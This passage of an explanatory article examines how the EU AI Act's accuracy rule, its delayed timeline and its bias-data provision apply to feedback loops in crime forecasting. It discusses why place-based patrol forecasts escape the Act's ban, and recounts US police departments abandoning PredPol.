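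Article 15 deals mainly with accuracy, robustness and security, and it sets no limit on feedback and prescribes no test for it. Accordingly, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of *distribution shift*, in which the data a model encounters come to differ from its training data. A developer who took only this view might check that average accuracy held up over time. That check could miss a growing accuracy gap for a small group, so the developer would also have to measure errors by group.

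No developer has to comply with the rule yet. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed it (law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The rule will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes lending, hiring and some law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval. The European Union said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

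Systems already on the market by the relevant date get a grace period until their design changes significantly. This could exempt many of the systems most affected by feedback, since they will have been learning from their own results for years. How many stay exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining on new data as a significant change of design.

Another part of the amending law, a new Article 4a, may matter sooner. It allows companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For systems outside the high-risk category, it specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, but it does not require companies to look for bias in these systems. Companies may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, is inadequate, and they must delete it once they have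 corrected the bias. A company that meets these conditions could measure each group's risk directly instead of guarding against every possible group, as distributionally robust optimization does.

### Why the rule does not reach patrol forecasts

The EU AI Act's ban on some crime predictions does not appear to cover the system in which Ensign and colleagues proved that runaway feedback can occur. The ban covers only predictions of whether a particular person will offend, and only if they rely solely on profiling or personality traits. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* includes an example of a permitted system that scores city areas by their past crime rates to help police decide where to send patrols.

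Such a system does not seem to be high-risk either. The European Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026, and in examples on its website for the AI Act, forecasts of where and when crime will occur fall outside the relevant categories if they do not profile individuals. Article 15 would then not apply, even if the system retrained every night on what its patrols had found.

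Forecasts about places generally fall outside the ban, on the reasoning that they do not judge any particular person. But the people who live in those places experience the extra patrols and stops. The Commission warns in its guidelines on prohibited practices that using historical crime data to predict people's behavior may reinforce bias, and it cites simulations by the EU's rights agency that were about places. If police use an area's score to assess someone who lives there, the system counts as one that predicts people, and the ban may apply. National police law and data protection law still apply to forecasts about places, and member states can restrict these forecasts further.

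### Departments that stopped

In the United States, many departments gave up PredPol without any such rule. Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions in 2021, 11 said they no longer used it, mostly because they did not find it useful. The police chief in Piscataway called it "a useless tool", and a spokesman in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said the department did not need to pay to learn that a shopping plaza had a shoplifting problem. Only the department in Elgin, Illinois, raised concerns about the racial and economic disparities.

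Other withdrawals followed public pressure. New Orleans ended its agreement with Palantir in 2018 after residents learned of it from the press, and Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020. PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023, but the business of forecasting crime by place continued. A larger company, SoundThinking, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product, though SoundThinking said it had not bought the code behind Geolitica's predictions.

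Richardson and colleagues argue that where a police department has a record of misconduct, nobody can reliably separate its good data from its bad, and that the public should be able to reject predictive policing tools. A wrong forecast also harms people who had no say in it. In Elgin and other cities with "crime-free housing" ordinances, a tenant can be evicted after contact with the police over a minor offense, even one by a guest. The software seems to have added little in places like Plainfield and Piscataway, so a department would need a good reason to accept such risks.

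The best argument for keeping crime forecasts comes from Pittsburgh, where patrols in predicted hot spots reduced serious violent crime with very few arrests. Abandoning forecasts could mean losing that protection, which mostly benefited non-white residents, and might not end the feedback. Elgin's police chief wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's. If those officers rely on where they made arrests last month, the feedback can continue without the software.

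These arguments are partly about different things, since Plainfield's results are evidence against a particular product and Pittsburgh's are evidence for a particular way of patrolling. A department can stop paying for software that does no better than its own crime map and still send foot patrols to places where residents report violence. The case for stopping altogether is much stronger for drug possession and other offenses that police mostly discover themselves.
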